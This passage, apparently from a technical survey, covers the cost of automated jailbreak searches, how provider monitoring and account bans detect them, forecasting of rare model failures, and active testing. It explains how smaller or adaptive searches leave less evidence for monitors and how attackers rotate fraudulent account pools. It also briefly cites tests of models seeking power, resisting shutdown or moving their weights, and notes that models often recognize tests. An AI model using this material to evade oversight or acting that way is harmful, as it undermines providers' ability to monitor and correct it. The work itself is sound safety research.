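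Most individuals would struggle to obtain 33,000 accounts, but large organizations have obtained similar numbers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The three campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, compared with 20 queries per account in the starting example. Distillation requests can look harmless individually, so a rule that counts harmful queries would rarely close the accounts that send them.

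### Why a shorter search leaves less evidence

In the formula for account costs, spending on accounts and spending on queries are both proportional to the number of queries, so a search that needs a tenth as many queries saves 90% of both. In the starting example, cutting the search to 66,000 queries saves $297 in query fees and $29,700 in account costs.

Using fewer queries can also keep the provider from noticing a search. If each query independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the search, the provider has a 63% chance of noticing a search of 1,000 queries and a 10% chance of noticing one of 100. For a search of 24 queries, about the average for a successful run against GPT-4 in the 2023 experiments by Chao and colleagues, the chance is only 2%. Efficiency does less to hide large searches. The provider is practically certain to notice a search whether it takes 660,000 queries or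 66,000, and would almost certainly notice even the bandit searches with about 9,000 exploration queries.

These figures hold only if efficient and inefficient searches send equally suspicious queries. If an adaptive search halves the number of queries, but the queries are so alike that each is twice as likely to reveal the search, the risk of detection hardly changes. Comparisons of search methods should therefore include the number of flagged queries as well as the total, and ideally the number of accounts a realistic monitor would have closed.

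A monitor that reviews a group of related queries only after several have accumulated cannot stop a search that succeeds sooner. It can still help afterwards if the attacker reuses the jailbreak, because each use adds to the evidence.

### False alarms when most users are harmless

A provider could catch more searches by flagging more queries, but it would also interrupt more ordinary users. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that a provider can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of benign traffic, and therefore recommends judging a monitor by how much misuse it catches at a chosen false-positive rate.

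Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If a share π of queries are attacks, and the detector flags a share r of attacks and f of harmless queries, then the share of flags that are correct is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If a service received a million queries a day and 100 of them were jailbreaks, the detector would catch nearly all 100 but also flag about 1,000 harmless queries, so only 9% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.01%.

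The real rates are uncertain and can change. Piet and colleagues had only 19,650 benign queries, so a rate of 0.1% is about 20 false alarms. They also assumed that attackers would not design jailbreaks to get past the detector. When they trained a detector on one month of data and left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels prevented most of this decline.

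At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor that Brown and colleagues tested would interrupt 14,700 out of a million benign conversations. In a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones, it would interrupt about 400 benign ones, more than the total number of harmful ones.

Stateful monitoring, which combines evidence from several queries, can make a decision about an account far more reliable. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that the detector flags half of attackers' queries and 0.1% of everyone else's. An account with one flag in two queries has only a 2.4% chance of belonging to an attacker. With two flags in four queries, the chance is 86%. A search that ends after two queries therefore leaves the provider with much less evidence.

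If false alarms are independent, as the calculation assumes, a rule that closes accounts after ten flags would very rarely affect most harmless users. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries would expect one flag and have about a one in nine million chance of reaching ten. But a business that sends 10,000 would expect ten flags and have a 54% chance of losing its account. A provider therefore needs to count flags within a limited period or relative to the number of queries.

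In practice, false alarms also cluster around certain users. If a virology laboratory's ordinary work triggers the detector on 5% of queries, the laboratory will reach ten flags after about 200 queries. Additional flags from the laboratory are weak evidence of an attack, because they come from the same mistake about the same subject.

### Legitimate testers, privacy and identity checks

A safety tester can look like an attacker, since both send many variants of harmful requests and keep trying after failures. The provider can exempt known testers from bans, but then it has to keep attackers from getting the same exemption. Anthropic reported in February that fraudsters often exploited its programs for security researchers, schools and startups, and that it had tightened the checks on these accounts. Strict checks could also exclude independent researchers who have no institution to vouch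 for them.

Stateful monitoring also requires the provider to keep more information about its users. Chen and colleagues warned that storing queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks. Their image detector needed to keep only 256 numbers per picture. Brown and colleagues' monitor has to keep the text of suspicious conversations, because its second language model reads them when it reviews a related request, possibly from another user. A shorter storage period protects users better, but makes it harder to connect the queries in a slow search.

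Privacy rules also make these monitors harder to evaluate. Piet and colleagues would have preferred to test on real traffic from providers but considered this impossible because of privacy restrictions, so they built their dataset from public sources. Outsiders can therefore measure a monitor's false-positive rate on public conversations, but not on those of the customers it would affect.

Identity checks raise the cost of replacing an account, and repeated checks also raise the cost of keeping one. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026), a paper on systems where one person can create many identities, observes that a single phone check or CAPTCHA lets an attacker accumulate identities and keep them at no further cost. If an attacker keeps 3,300 accounts for six months, a single $1 check per account costs $3,300 in total, while monthly $1 checks cost $19,800. Repeated checks do less against a search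 whose accounts last no more than a day, because the attacker has to buy new ones anyway.

A provider can also request identification only after it sees signs of abuse. This suits a detector with many false alarms, because most innocent users can pass the check and continue, whereas a ban would cut them off. The check mainly burdens people who lack suitable documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

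### Limits on accounts and on groups of accounts

How much a per-account limit slows an attacker depends on how much it costs to open more accounts. At 100 queries a day, a search of 660,000 queries would take one account 18 years, but 6,600 accounts could finish it in a day. Opening more accounts doesn't raise a limit on a cluster of similar queries, provided that the monitor recognizes the queries as related.

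Limits applied across accounts can punish people for what strangers do. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) considers cases where the same visible traffic could come from one coordinated group or from several independent users. A thousand similar requests could come from one attacker's search or from a thousand students with the same assignment. Similarity alone may justify a closer look at a request, but closing an account should usually require evidence about that account as well.

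The provider can strengthen that evidence by linking accounts through payments or technical data, which also raises the attacker's cost per query. Suppose an attacker buys 1,000 accounts at $1 each and uses them one after another, sending 20 queries from each before it closes, for a total of 20,000 queries. If the tenth closure lets the provider identify and close all the others, the same $1,000 buys only 200 queries. At that rate, a search of 660,000 queries would cost $3.3 million.

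Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how the company tries to trace suspicious accounts to a specific organization instead of banning them one at a time. Anthropic also blocks requests when it is confident that they belong to a distillation campaign. When it sees signs of abuse, it can require identity verification, and it bans accounts that fail. But after Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool.

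Anthropic (2026) reports 1.45 million account bans in the second half of 2025, more than twice the 690,000 that Anthropic (2025) reported for the first half. The 33,000 closures in the starting example would be about 2% of the second-half total. A provider could therefore close every account used in the search without realizing they were connected, unless it also compared their queries.

It is hard to tell from the same figures how many bans were mistakes. Users filed 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, or about 0.12% of the number it had imposed. The true error rate could be higher, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and some justified appeals may fail. Anthropic's total also includes bans for breaking its rules on supported countries, so it does not measure how many people tried to jailbreak a model.

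Less information is available about OpenAI's enforcement. Davies and colleagues expect that repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban, but do not say how many flags or how much time that would take. Those two numbers largely determine whether an automated search costs hundreds of dollars or hundreds of thousands. A provider has good reason not to publish them, since an attacker could use them to plan. It could still let an outside evaluator run a search on ordinary accounts, with bans enabled, and publish only how many accounts the evaluator lost.

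## Forecasting failures at deployment scale from a small test

Before release, a developer can only test a model, usually on far fewer queries than it will receive once deployed. If the model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.03%, or 30,000 failures in 100 million similar queries. Lowering that limit to three failures would take 100 million tests without a failure, as many as the deployment itself. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty with ordinary accuracy in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, where bounding an error rate near 0.001% by plain sampling is impractical.

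### The elicitation probability of a query

A test that finds no failures doesn't show how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recover some of this information using each query's elicitation probability. Replies to the same query vary, and this is the probability that a sampled reply shows the behavior in question. One query might produce the behavior once in a billion replies and another once in 50, but a test that collects a single reply to each would probably record both as safe.

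If a deployment consists of n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and one reply to each, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. A few queries with high failure probabilities often account for most of it. If 999 queries each fail one time in a million and one query fails 5% of the time, that one query accounts for 98% of the expected failures. Small probabilities can also add up over many queries.

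Jones and colleagues forecast two other quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries, and the behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%. Both depend on the upper end of the distribution, where a small test has few queries. A test of 1,000 queries contains on average one query from the riskiest 0.1% and probably none from the riskiest 0.001%.

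### Extrapolating from the highest values

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. The developer wants Q(100,000), say, from a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and spreads out the tiny values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest value in a big sample follows one of three families of distributions. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of staying below x is

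exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, the chance of exceeding it is therefore close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), because 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is small. The largest of N scores exceeds a high value about N times as often as a single score does. This shifts the logarithm by a constant and leaves its slope alone, so for single scores too,

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

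with a negative slope a. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ gives −(log n + b)/a. Converting back to probabilities gives

−log Q(n) ≈ e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

This is the same kind of power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to repeated attempts, but here n counts different queries. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the power law it falls by the same fraction each time n grows tenfold.

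| Number of queries, n | Q(n) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 100 million | 30% |

The same line gives the behavior frequency. The line reaches 10% at about 2.6 million queries, so about one query in 2.6 million would fail at least 10% of the time. Even a perfect line would not predict the worst query exactly, because the highest failure probability among n random queries exceeds Q(n) only about 63% of the time.

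The theory does not determine which of the three families applies. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family by analogy with how a model's prediction error falls as training grows, so only experiments can show whether it fits.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The misuse experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each, and Jones and colleagues forecast the behavior of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it. A developer can calculate this probability directly from the model, but a tester with black-box access has to estimate it from replies.

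A second set of experiments used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model. Multiple-choice questions tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would seek power, resist shutdown or move its own weights elsewhere.

The tests contained 100 to 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments contained 10,000 to 90,000, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk. The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ten. Jones and colleagues call this log-normal, but it differs from Biroli's assumption that log p itself is normal. The table converts their average errors into the typical factor by which a forecast was too high or too low.

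| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 50 | 250 |
| Misuse, behavior frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions, behavior frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The average error was a factor of 50, but 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must have raised the average. With 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment, 86% were within a factor of ten. The line's forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

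The fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harmful help, since a model can give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 queries and at least 100 replies to each, counting a reply as a failure if it contained the key word. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst. When a query failed more than half the time in deployment but none had done so in the test, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. This is the most relevant result for a release decision, although the deployments were at most 100 times as large as the tests.

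The forecasts were less useful for automated red teaming. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who wants the single most effective attack query and can have either a cheap model write many queries or an expensive one write a tenth to a hundredth as many. Across 223 settings, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, which is when a wrong choice matters most.

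### Tails that are not straight

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same method on real prompts labelled toxic in a public dataset of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though it extrapolated only from 250 prompts to 2,050.

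Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three sources, including chance and curvature. Chance in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Curvature makes the forecast too low if scores rise faster than a straight line as queries get rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly.

The third source is a rare kind of query that the test lacks. If one query in 10,000 uses an unusual format that often defeats the model, a test of 1,000 has only a 10% chance of including one, while a deployment of a million will have about 100. If the test includes none, no formula can recover this risk from its 1,000 scores. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model to make its tail easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of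 about 60, but they had to include the rare attacks in the training data.

### Measuring small probabilities from replies

If a query has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, 100 replies to it have a 90% chance of containing no failure, which leaves the query without a usable score. Noise also inflates the highest scores. If 1,000 queries all had a true probability of 1%, three or four of them would fail at least five times in 100 replies by luck, and the tester would fit the line to those queries. A tester can remove this bias by collecting fresh replies to the highest-scoring queries and discarding the old ones.

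A developer with access to the model's weights can estimate small probabilities from fewer replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling, which draws replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference between the two versions. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. On five open models, importance sampling matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

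Angell and colleagues also had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around any safeguards. Rewording alone often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the probability rose from 0.02% to 45% with the most harmful rewording. A test with only one wording of each request can therefore miss much of the tail, even if it covers every subject.

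The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only the model's replies. It starts with a random set of prompts, finds the tenth, for example, that produce the most extreme replies, generates new prompts whose replies are at least as extreme, and repeats. If a fifth of the prompts cause the failure after three such steps, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%. The method worked with as few as 200 evaluations on models including GPT-5.4, but the failures were overlong replies, whose length gives a graded measure of how close each prompt came to causing a failure. The prompts were also artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

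As with repeated attempts, a judge's false alarms set a minimum for every measured probability, and here that minimum hides the true differences between safer queries. Forecasts also depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that the ratio between two models' expected failures changed when every reply that was not a refusal counted as a failure, rather than only harmful replies.

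### Ordinary users and attackers

The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. For ordinary users, past queries are a reasonable guide to future ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with earlier OpenAI models, had a new model write the next reply, and counted failures in 20 categories. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. They did not extrapolate to rarer failures.

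Hard test prompts, chosen because they had caused failures before, predicted ordinary use less well than the simulation did. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a category of forbidden content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change 12 times and the hard prompts 7 times. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing rose from 11.4% to 16.3%, but the rate in real traffic fell from 31.0 to 23.6 per 100,000 replies. Models can also often recognize such tests, and may behave differently when they do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic.

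An attacker who adapts breaks the assumption in a more basic way, because the number of queries no longer determines how far into the tail the attacker gets. In the worked example, someone drawing queries at random would need about 2.6 million to find one that produces a failure 10% of the time. An attacker who keeps improving the best query so far might find one within a hundred queries, and could then send it repeatedly. Jones and colleagues restricted their misuse experiments to attackers who do not adapt, and left changes in the queries for later work.

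Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two query distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have arbitrarily different worst cases in a large enough deployment. When they drew test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks in the password game and deployment prompts from the other families, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

A developer should therefore forecast failures from ordinary users and attackers separately. Suppose a model fails on one in 10 million of its 100 million ordinary queries, and on 5% of 10,000 attack queries. Ordinary users then cause ten failures and attackers cause 500, although attackers send only 0.01% of the traffic. A forecast from randomly generated attack queries is best treated as a minimum for what attackers can achieve, since they can always sample at random themselves. To forecast the results of a particular automated search,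 a developer could run it many times, score the best query from each run, and extrapolate over runs instead of queries, but the forecast would apply only to that search.

### Setting the test size and updating the forecast

Jones and colleagues tried extrapolating by a factor of about 1,000. To stay within that range, a developer who expects 100 million ordinary queries needs a test of at least 100,000. The developer can first check the method within the test by predicting the worst of 90,000 queries from 1,000 others, and repeating this with different subsets. If the predictions are usually too low by a factor of ten, the developer needs at least that much margin in the real forecast, or a larger test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that low estimates can miss real failures, while high ones cause false alarms and misdirect auditing. The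 margin should depend on which of these would be worse.

Finding new kinds of failure takes a larger sample than a clean pass-or-fail test. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten kinds. For a 95% chance of noticing all those above a given rate, each must appear about 20 times on average, so the sample size is roughly

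20 / rate.

The 700,000 conversations could therefore reveal kinds of failure that occur in at least 0.00286% of conversations, or about 20 of them. Revealing a kind of failure that occurs once in a million conversations would require a sample of 20 million. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

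After release, the developer can combine the forecast with what happens. Suppose the forecast is one failure per million queries, and the developer gives it as much weight as one failure observed in a million queries. A standard Bayesian update then gives

(1 + failures found) / (1 million + queries audited).

An audit of five million queries would raise the estimate to 2.7 failures per million if it found 15 failures, and lower it to 0.17 per million if it found none. An audit that catches half of all failures is equivalent to a perfect audit of half as many queries, so finding 15 failures in the same five million queries would raise the estimate to 4.6 per million.

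Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, which can give warning before a failure occurs. In the worked example, the line predicts a highest probability of about 6.5% after a million queries and 30% only after 100 million. If the developer finds a query that fails 30% of the time within the first million, the tail is probably heavier than the test suggested, and the developer should refit the line or restrict the model's use.

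Checking after release also exposes errors in the test itself. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The true rate was 21 times as high, at 35.2. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model, so a larger sample of conversations would not have corrected them.

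## Active testing: choosing which evaluations to run

A random sample can support a forecast, but if the model rarely fails, nearly all the tests go to queries it handles safely. A tester on a limited budget can use a surrogate model to choose more useful queries. Which queries are useful depends on the goal:

- Active learning aims to improve a predictor, such as a safeguard classifier, so it chooses the queries whose results would improve the predictions most.
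- Active search aims to find as many failures as possible.
- Active testing aims to estimate an average, such as the failure rate, as precisely as possible from few results.

A query that is almost certain to cause a failure is ideal for active search but of little use for active learning, because the predictor already predicts the failure. If a query fails at random half the time and the predictor already gives it a 50% chance of failing, more results can't improve the predictor, but the randomness still affects an estimate of the failure rate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, found that a popular active-learning rule that ignores this randomness gave less precise estimates than a simple rule that included it.

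### Searching for as many failures as possible

*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) scores an active search by the number of targets it finds within a fixed number of queries. The best choice for the last query is the candidate most likely to be a target, but earlier in the search a less likely candidate can be better.

Suppose a tester has two queries and three prompts. Prompts A and B exploit the same weakness, so there is a 30% chance that both cause failures and a 70% chance that neither does. Prompt C is unrelated and has a 40% chance of causing a failure. A greedy search sends C and then A or B, and finds 0.7 failures on average. A better search starts with A. If A causes a failure, the tester sends B, which is certain to cause another. If A doesn't, the tester sends C. This search finds 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88 failures on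 average.

Planning every query this way becomes impractical as the number of queries grows. The computation grows as (2n)^ℓ for n candidates and ℓ queries, so planning five queries over 1,000 prompts means considering about 32 quadrillion possibilities. Garnett and colleagues prove that a search that plans fewer steps ahead can do worse, by an arbitrarily large factor, than one that plans further.

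*Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2017) proves the stronger result that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a fixed fraction, however small, of the targets an ideal search would find on average. The proof constructs pools in which a small "secret set" of items encodes the location of a large group of targets. An ideal search with unlimited computing time can use the secret set, but a polynomial-time search almost never comes across it.

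*Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) shows that adding a proxy that is easier to run than the real test doesn't remove this difficulty. In these worst cases, even a proxy that is always right is not enough unless the tester can query it exponentially many times. A model with a hidden backdoor, where a few unusual inputs trigger many failures, might come close to such a case, but the theorem does not show that ordinary models do.

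Jiang and colleagues also designed a practical method that takes the whole remaining budget into account. It scores each candidate by adding its chance of being a target to the number of further targets the tester could expect to find by choosing all the remaining queries at once after seeing the result. In one experiment, 500 points lay in a square, with targets near the centre and the corners, and each search started at the centre with 200 queries. A search that planned two steps ahead mostly stayed near the centre, while the new method also explored the corners and found about 40 more targets. A red team that plans only a step or two ahead could likewise use most of its queries on the first weakness it finds.

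### Why a search overstates the failure rate

Suppose that 100 prompts in a pool of 1,000 look suspicious. A tester tries 50 of these and 50 of the other 900, and finds ten failures in the first group and none in the second. The raw failure rate is 10%, but half of the tests came from a group that makes up only a tenth of the pool. Each suspicious prompt tested represents two prompts in the pool, and each of the others represents 18, so the weighted estimate is

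(10 × 2 + 0 × 18) / 1,000 = 2%.

The true rate could still be much higher. After 50 tests without a failure, a failure rate of up to 5.8% among the other 900 prompts remains plausible at 95% confidence, so the overall rate could be as high as about 7%.

Testing suspicious prompts more often helps find failures much more than it helps estimate the overall failure rate. If the true failure rates are 20% in the suspicious group and 1% in the other, 100 tests split evenly between the groups find 10.5 failures on average, compared with 2.9 for 100 random tests. The even split finds 3.6 times as many failures, but its weighted estimate is only as precise as one from about 144 random tests.

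When a surrogate updates its choices after each result, the weights also have to allow for the prompts already used. Kossen and colleagues use a formula called LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator:

estimate = (1/M) Σ v_m ℓ_m

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1).

Here N is the number of prompts in the pool, M is the number of tests, and q_m is the probability with which the tester chose prompt m at step m. The result ℓ_m is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If every choice is uniformly random, every weight is 1. In the example, if the first of the 100 tests is equally likely to come from either group, its weight is 0.28 for a suspicious prompt and 1.72 for one of the others. A poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still correct on average.

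The most precise estimates come from choosing prompts in proportion to their expected loss, which for a pass-or-fail test is the probability of failure. The expected loss isn't known in advance, so the surrogate has to predict it. On image classifiers, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler datasets, and about half as many on a harder one. In another test, choosing by the classifier's own uncertainty was worse than random sampling, presumably because its uncertainty estimates were poor. A surrogate of a different type that needed little compute did best there, because its mistakes differed from the classifier's.

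Weights can make the estimate very inaccurate when a prompt has a very small chance of selection. Suppose a surrogate rates one prompt as so safe that its chance of being the first of 100 tests is a hundredth of what it would be under uniform random selection. If the tester chooses it first and it causes a failure, its weight is about 90, and this one failure adds about 90 percentage points to the estimate. Far more often, the tester never chooses it and the estimate is slightly too low.

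Reserving some of the budget for random choices prevents such extreme weights. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, choose prompts with probability

(1 − ε) × surrogate's probability + ε × random probability.

If ε is 0.1, each prompt's chance of being selected is at least a tenth of what it would be under random sampling, and no weight exceeds 10. The proof that the confidence intervals become accurate as the number of tests grows also requires such a minimum probability. Even so, random sampling beat LURE on both image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly.

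### Active testing of language models

Early methods retrained the surrogate after every few labels, which takes a lot of computation when the surrogate is a language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead give a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt and then leave it unchanged. The surrogate can also be much smaller than the model under test. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for choosing tests of a 70-billion-parameter model.

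Standard active testing saves labels but not queries, because it needs the target model's output on the whole pool before choosing what to label. Berrada and colleagues also tried choosing prompts by the surrogate's uncertainty alone, so the target had to answer only those prompts. This still worked well. A tester with black-box access who pays for each query would need this version.

They compared their method with random sampling on four text-classification tasks, with budgets of up to 400 labels. The median reduction in error was 32%. If this refers to squared error, their usual measure, random sampling would need about 1.5 times as many labels to be as accurate, which is a useful but modest difference. The tasks included judging film reviews and recognizing hate speech, and the study did not cover jailbreaks.

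The method failed in one case, when a large surrogate tested a model of the same size on film reviews, because some of the reviews had wrong labels. Of the 136 examples on which the model had the highest loss, 67% were mislabeled, and removing all 136 solved the problem. A strong surrogate predicts the right label, so it probably gave the mislabeled examples a low chance of selection. When the method did select one, the wrong label produced a large loss with a large weight.

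A judge's false alarms can do the same in safety testing. In the example with 1,000 prompts, one false alarm among the 50 ordinary prompts tested would raise the weighted estimate from 2% to 3.8%. A person should therefore check the failures with the largest weights first.

An automated judge can still save expert labels. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues assume that a tester has a cheap prediction for every item in the pool and replaces each result ℓ with

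ℓ − λ × (cheap prediction of ℓ − average cheap prediction).

The subtracted term averages to zero over the pool, so it removes variation that the prediction explains without changing the expected estimate. With the best λ, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its previous value, where ρ is the correlation between the original estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance, while one of 0.3 leaves 91%.

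In tests with 500 labels on tabular and image data, this method usually gave lower errors than random sampling and earlier active methods. A developer could apply it by running an automated judge on every reply and paying experts to read a few of them. This would reduce the number of expert labels but not the number of queries.

### Estimating the rate and finding failures with one surrogate

Huang and colleagues designed ProEval to serve both goals with the same Gaussian process. To estimate a failure rate, it predicts the result for every prompt in the pool and averages the predictions, so it needs no weights. It chooses the test that would most reduce the uncertainty of that average. This choice does not depend on earlier results, so a tester can plan a batch in advance.

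On four benchmarks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ProEval often needed only one or two tests to get within one percentage point of the true error rate, because it started from other models' results on the same questions. The baselines, random sampling and four weighted methods, needed 8 to 65 times as many tests as ProEval.

With so few tests, nearly all the information in the estimate comes from the other models, so a weakness that only the new model has would barely affect it. Starting from the wrong models raised the error by up to 100 times in one comparison. To prevent this, ProEval groups models with similar results on other benchmarks, and it gives no estimate if the new model's group contains fewer than three models. For new benchmarks without earlier results, one version beat random sampling on six of nine datasets. On one of the other three, a set of conversations with human safety ratings,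 its error was 26 percentage points, compared with 10 for random sampling.

Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, but the proof assumes that the earlier models greatly outnumber the tests, and their study included only 16 models. LURE does not require this assumption. Testers using ProEval could also run a small random sample to check its predictions.

To find failures, ProEval instead keeps only the candidates that are likely enough to fail and tests the one with the most uncertain prediction. With fixed pools of questions, 48% of its tests on a reasoning benchmark and 30% on a mathematics benchmark found a wrong answer, compared with 17.3% and 7% for random choice.

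A language model can also write new questions based on examples that the surrogate selects. On mathematics, 27.7% of these questions caused errors, compared with 6.3% when the instructions were the same but the examples were chosen at random. The gain was less consistent on the reasoning benchmark, where 30.3% of questions written without any guidance caused errors and the guided methods ranged from 26% to 40.3%. These failures were wrong answers, not harmful ones. The study used its safety benchmarks, which measured how well models agreed with human safety ratings, only to test the estimates.

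### Which prompts to test again

A tester who has already sent every prompt a few times must decide which ones to send again. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, studied this choice in September with 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. They collected five replies to each prompt from two small open models, then ran a separate test with 150 replies per prompt to see which failures the first test had missed.

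| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing replies, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failing replies, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 replies | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 replies | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 replies but at least one in 150 | 790 | 214 |

Five replies per prompt were enough to estimate the overall failure rate, but they missed about half of Qwen's failing prompts and more than two-thirds of Gemma's.

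Broadwater and Broadwater trained a surrogate on the first five replies, using embeddings and simple text features such as length, and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. For Qwen, 40.8% of the top-ranked tenth failed in the longer test, compared with 16.0% of all the prompts that had passed the first test. This is 2.54 times as many failures as random selection would find. For Gemma, the factor was 1.87.

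Ranking prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed was much simpler and did almost as well, with factors of 2.40 and 1.68. A tester could therefore get most of the benefit from a similarity search, without training a surrogate. Choosing the longest prompts did worse than random selection for Qwen, with a factor of 0.82.

Each of these rules samples 150 replies for every prompt it selects, which may not be the best way to divide the budget. For Qwen, testing the surrogate's top tenth takes 73,950 replies and finds 201 of the 790 hidden failures, or 25%. The same number of replies would give all 4,923 remaining prompts about 15 more each. If every hidden failure occurred in 2% of replies, this even split would find about 26% of them. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the first few replies to a prompt tend to find more failures than the same number of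 later ones.

A better rule would combine the surrogate's ranking with the results so far. Suppose the surrogate predicts failure rates of 2% for one prompt and 0.5% for another, which the tester represents as Beta(0.4, 19.6) and Beta(0.4, 79.6). After n replies without a failure, the first prompt's chance of failing on the next reply is 0.4/(20 + n). After 60 replies this falls to 0.5%, the same as the second prompt's, and from then on the tester should alternate between the two.

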